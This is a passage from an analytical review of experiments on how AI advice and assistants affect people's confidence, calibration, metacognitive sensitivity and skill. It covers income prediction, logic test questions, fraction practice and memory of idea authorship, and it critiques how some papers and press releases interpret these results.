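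Conventional training avoids the problem by telling people about their own calibration. But estimating a person's calibration often takes 100 or more answers, and many programs also require expert teaching over several sessions. Showing people an AI's probabilities takes almost no time or money. However, if people learn only a general level of caution from it, the benefit is roughly that of a fixed recalibration rule, except that they keep it when nobody is recalibrating their answers.

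### Confidence that drifts toward the AI's

People may adopt an AI's level of certainty even when nobody intends to teach them. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age, occupation and education. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 more alone. The AI was correct 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. On their own, participants were correct about 64% of the time.

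In the middle block, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's, so the measurement did not simply reflect acceptance of its advice. Their average confidence still moved toward 80.4%, and the gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. In the last block, without the AI, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start.

Participants' confidence drifted toward the AI's whether they used it as an adviser, had their answers combined with its answers, or only watched it decide, with no clear difference between the three roles. The drift was weaker among people who learned after each question whether they had been right. By the last block, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

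Moving closer to the AI's confidence can improve or worsen a person's calibration, depending on where they start. For someone who is right 64% of the time, moving toward 80% confidence worsens calibration if they start at 70% and improves it if they start at 90%. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to it would have worsened their calibration. Only 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI.

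*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites this experiment as showing that calibration got worse for the overconfident majority, but the evidence is less direct. Li and colleagues compared different people within the same block and found that, among these 201 participants, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, because at a given accuracy, an overconfident person whose confidence is closer to 80% is also further from their actual accuracy. Comparing calibration error before and after would have been a better test, though a noisy one. With 40 questions spread evenly over four bins, even a perfectly calibrated person would have an expected calibration error of about 0.12 by chance.

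The experiment also had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI, so some of the rise in confidence could have come from practice. Li and colleagues point out that people who started out more confident than the AI tended to become less confident, which a general rise would not explain. But unusually high averages tend to fall when researchers measure them again, whatever happens in between.

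The white-blood-cell experiment only partly supports the idea of drift. People who saw cautious probabilities became more cautious, as expected. Drift should also have made people who saw the calibrated display more extreme, since more than 80% of its probabilities were near 0 or 100% and only about half of their own were, but they did not change. Perhaps novices who are already very sure of themselves can learn caution from an AI more easily than further certainty.

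### How well people judge their own scores

Neither of these experiments measured metacognitive sensitivity. Studies of self-assessment sometimes do, but their best-known results are usually about average overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. A person can have no average overconfidence and still know little about her own limits. Suppose she is 90% sure of each of ten answers and 50% sure of each of another ten, and gets seven right in each set. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 70%, but she is poorly calibrated and has no metacognitive sensitivity.

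Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test using ChatGPT, which they had to message at least once per question. On average, they got 13.0 right but believed they had got 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who took the same test without AI averaged 9.5 right. In a statistical model, the tendency to overestimate was about twice as high in the AI group as in the earlier sample.

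The second study had its own comparison group and offered both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. It does not show the same difference.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Questions right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People's estimates rose about as much as their scores, so both groups overestimated themselves by nearly the same amount. The groups were also equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues describe the second study as a replication. It reproduced the higher scores and the large overestimates, but it provides no evidence that ChatGPT caused the overestimates.

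Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". If we read the slider as a percentage, the AI group was about 85% confident and 67% accurate, while the other group was about 75% confident and 49% accurate. By this measure, people with AI were less overconfident: they overestimated their accuracy by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 27 for the other group. Participants did not give probabilities, so these figures are rough, but they show how much the conclusion can depend on the measure.

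Without AI, people with low scores usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that the pattern was weaker when people used ChatGPT, and they report that it disappeared in their model. AI help had made people's scores more alike, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have left everyone equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they had done.

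These estimates all concern work done with the AI, but participants in the first study also estimated how many questions they would have got right without it. Their average estimate was 11.6 both before and after the session, about two more than people actually get right without AI. Using ChatGPT for 20 questions apparently neither inflated nor corrected people's opinion of their unaided ability.

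Public accounts are less careful. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, presents AI as the cause of the overestimates and reports that participants "all overestimated" their performance, although the paper says that some judged it very accurately. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, defines calibration correctly but uses these overestimates of total scores as the main evidence that AI leaves calibration worse or no better. Koch also argues that AI widened the gap between belief and performance, because scores rose by about three points while people overestimated them by about four. Those two numbers can't show that the gap widened, since people without AI also overestimated by about four.

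People can also show that they know their limits by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, "I don't know" fell from 44% of responses without AI to 3% with it, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. When the researchers paid for accuracy, "I don't know" responses with AI rose only to 8% and accuracy only to 16%.

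Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy is little evidence of how AI advice affects accuracy on average. The near disappearance of "I don't know" answers is more informative, because participants could not tell in advance that the advice was bad. But someone who stops saying "I don't know" may trust the AI more than herself, which is reasonable if it is usually right. To measure people's sensitivity to the quality of advice, an experiment would have to mix good and bad advice and check whether they said "I don't know" more often when the advice was bad.

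### Practicing fractions with an assistant

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that tested people after removing the AI and also measured sensitivity. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to develop one, because a machine does the work. In the experiment, 704 people in Britain practiced ten fraction problems, then took a six-question test without help. One group practiced alone. The other four groups had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only if they asked.

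People who practiced with only the assistant got 77% of the practice problems right, compared with 68% for those who practiced alone. On the test, the assistant group got 62% right and the group that practiced alone got 65%. The test difference of 2.6 percentage points could be due to chance, but the interval around it runs from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 5.1, so the experiment does not rule out substantial harm.

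Two of the groups with an assistant also got a short note after each problem, describing how they had used it and how much of the work they had done themselves. The notes reduced requests for full answers and improved test scores by about 5 points, with an interval from just below zero to 10.7. People who got only the notes scored 67%, about the same as those who had practiced alone. The notes may therefore have offset a loss from using the assistant without making it better than no assistant. The researchers also tried awarding fewer points to people who asked for more help, but this did not improve test scores.

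Before the test, participants predicted how many of the six questions they would get right. Every group underestimated its score, by 0.5 to 0.9 of a question, with no significant difference between groups. Fernandes and colleagues also measured average overconfidence, but their participants overestimated their scores. The results may differ because the fraction learners had seen the correct solution after every practice problem and were predicting what they would do alone, while the people with logic questions got no such feedback.

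The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity either. The average AUC was 0.75 for people who had practiced alone, 0.70 for those who had used the assistant without notes or point penalties, and 0.72 to 0.76 in the other three groups. But AUC compares a person's right answers with her wrong ones, so it cannot be calculated for anyone who got all six questions right or all six wrong, and only 401 of the 704 people had one. Someone with five right answers and one wrong has just five pairs to compare, and each pair in the wrong order lowers her AUC by 0.2.

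Individual AUCs therefore varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.3. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% interval for the difference in AUC between the unrestricted assistant and no AI is about −0.14 to +0.04. The experiment gives no good evidence that the assistant weakened people's sense of which answers were right, but it could easily have missed a moderate loss. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, so the researchers could also estimate calibration.

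### After a week, a term or several months

The experiments that tested people without the AI all did so within a single session. The participants were online workers with no special training in the task, which was to judge cells, incomes or fractions. A novice who becomes more cautious about blood cells may be as overconfident as before the next day, or when judging a different kind of image. Trained pathologists, whose knowledge gives them more reason to be confident, may respond differently to an AI's probabilities.

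In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people thought of ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to remember which ideas and sentences had come from them. They did worst when they had used the chatbot for only one of the two steps. They also overestimated how often they were right, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These figures again measure average overconfidence, and they combine work done with and without AI, so they don't show that AI caused it. Participants were less confident about work that had involved the chatbot, which suggests some awareness that their memory of it was less reliable.

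Koch describes longer-term evidence on skill from a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which 994 students practiced mathematics over a school term. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 assistant did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students with a version designed to protect learning largely avoided this loss. According to Maier and colleagues, students who had used the ordinary assistant did not recognize that their performance had declined.

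Experts may lose skill too. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors, after months of using AI during colonoscopies, found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. As with the radiologists, we can't tell from detection rates alone whether the doctors' discrimination got worse or they became less willing to call something suspicious when a computer hadn't flagged it.
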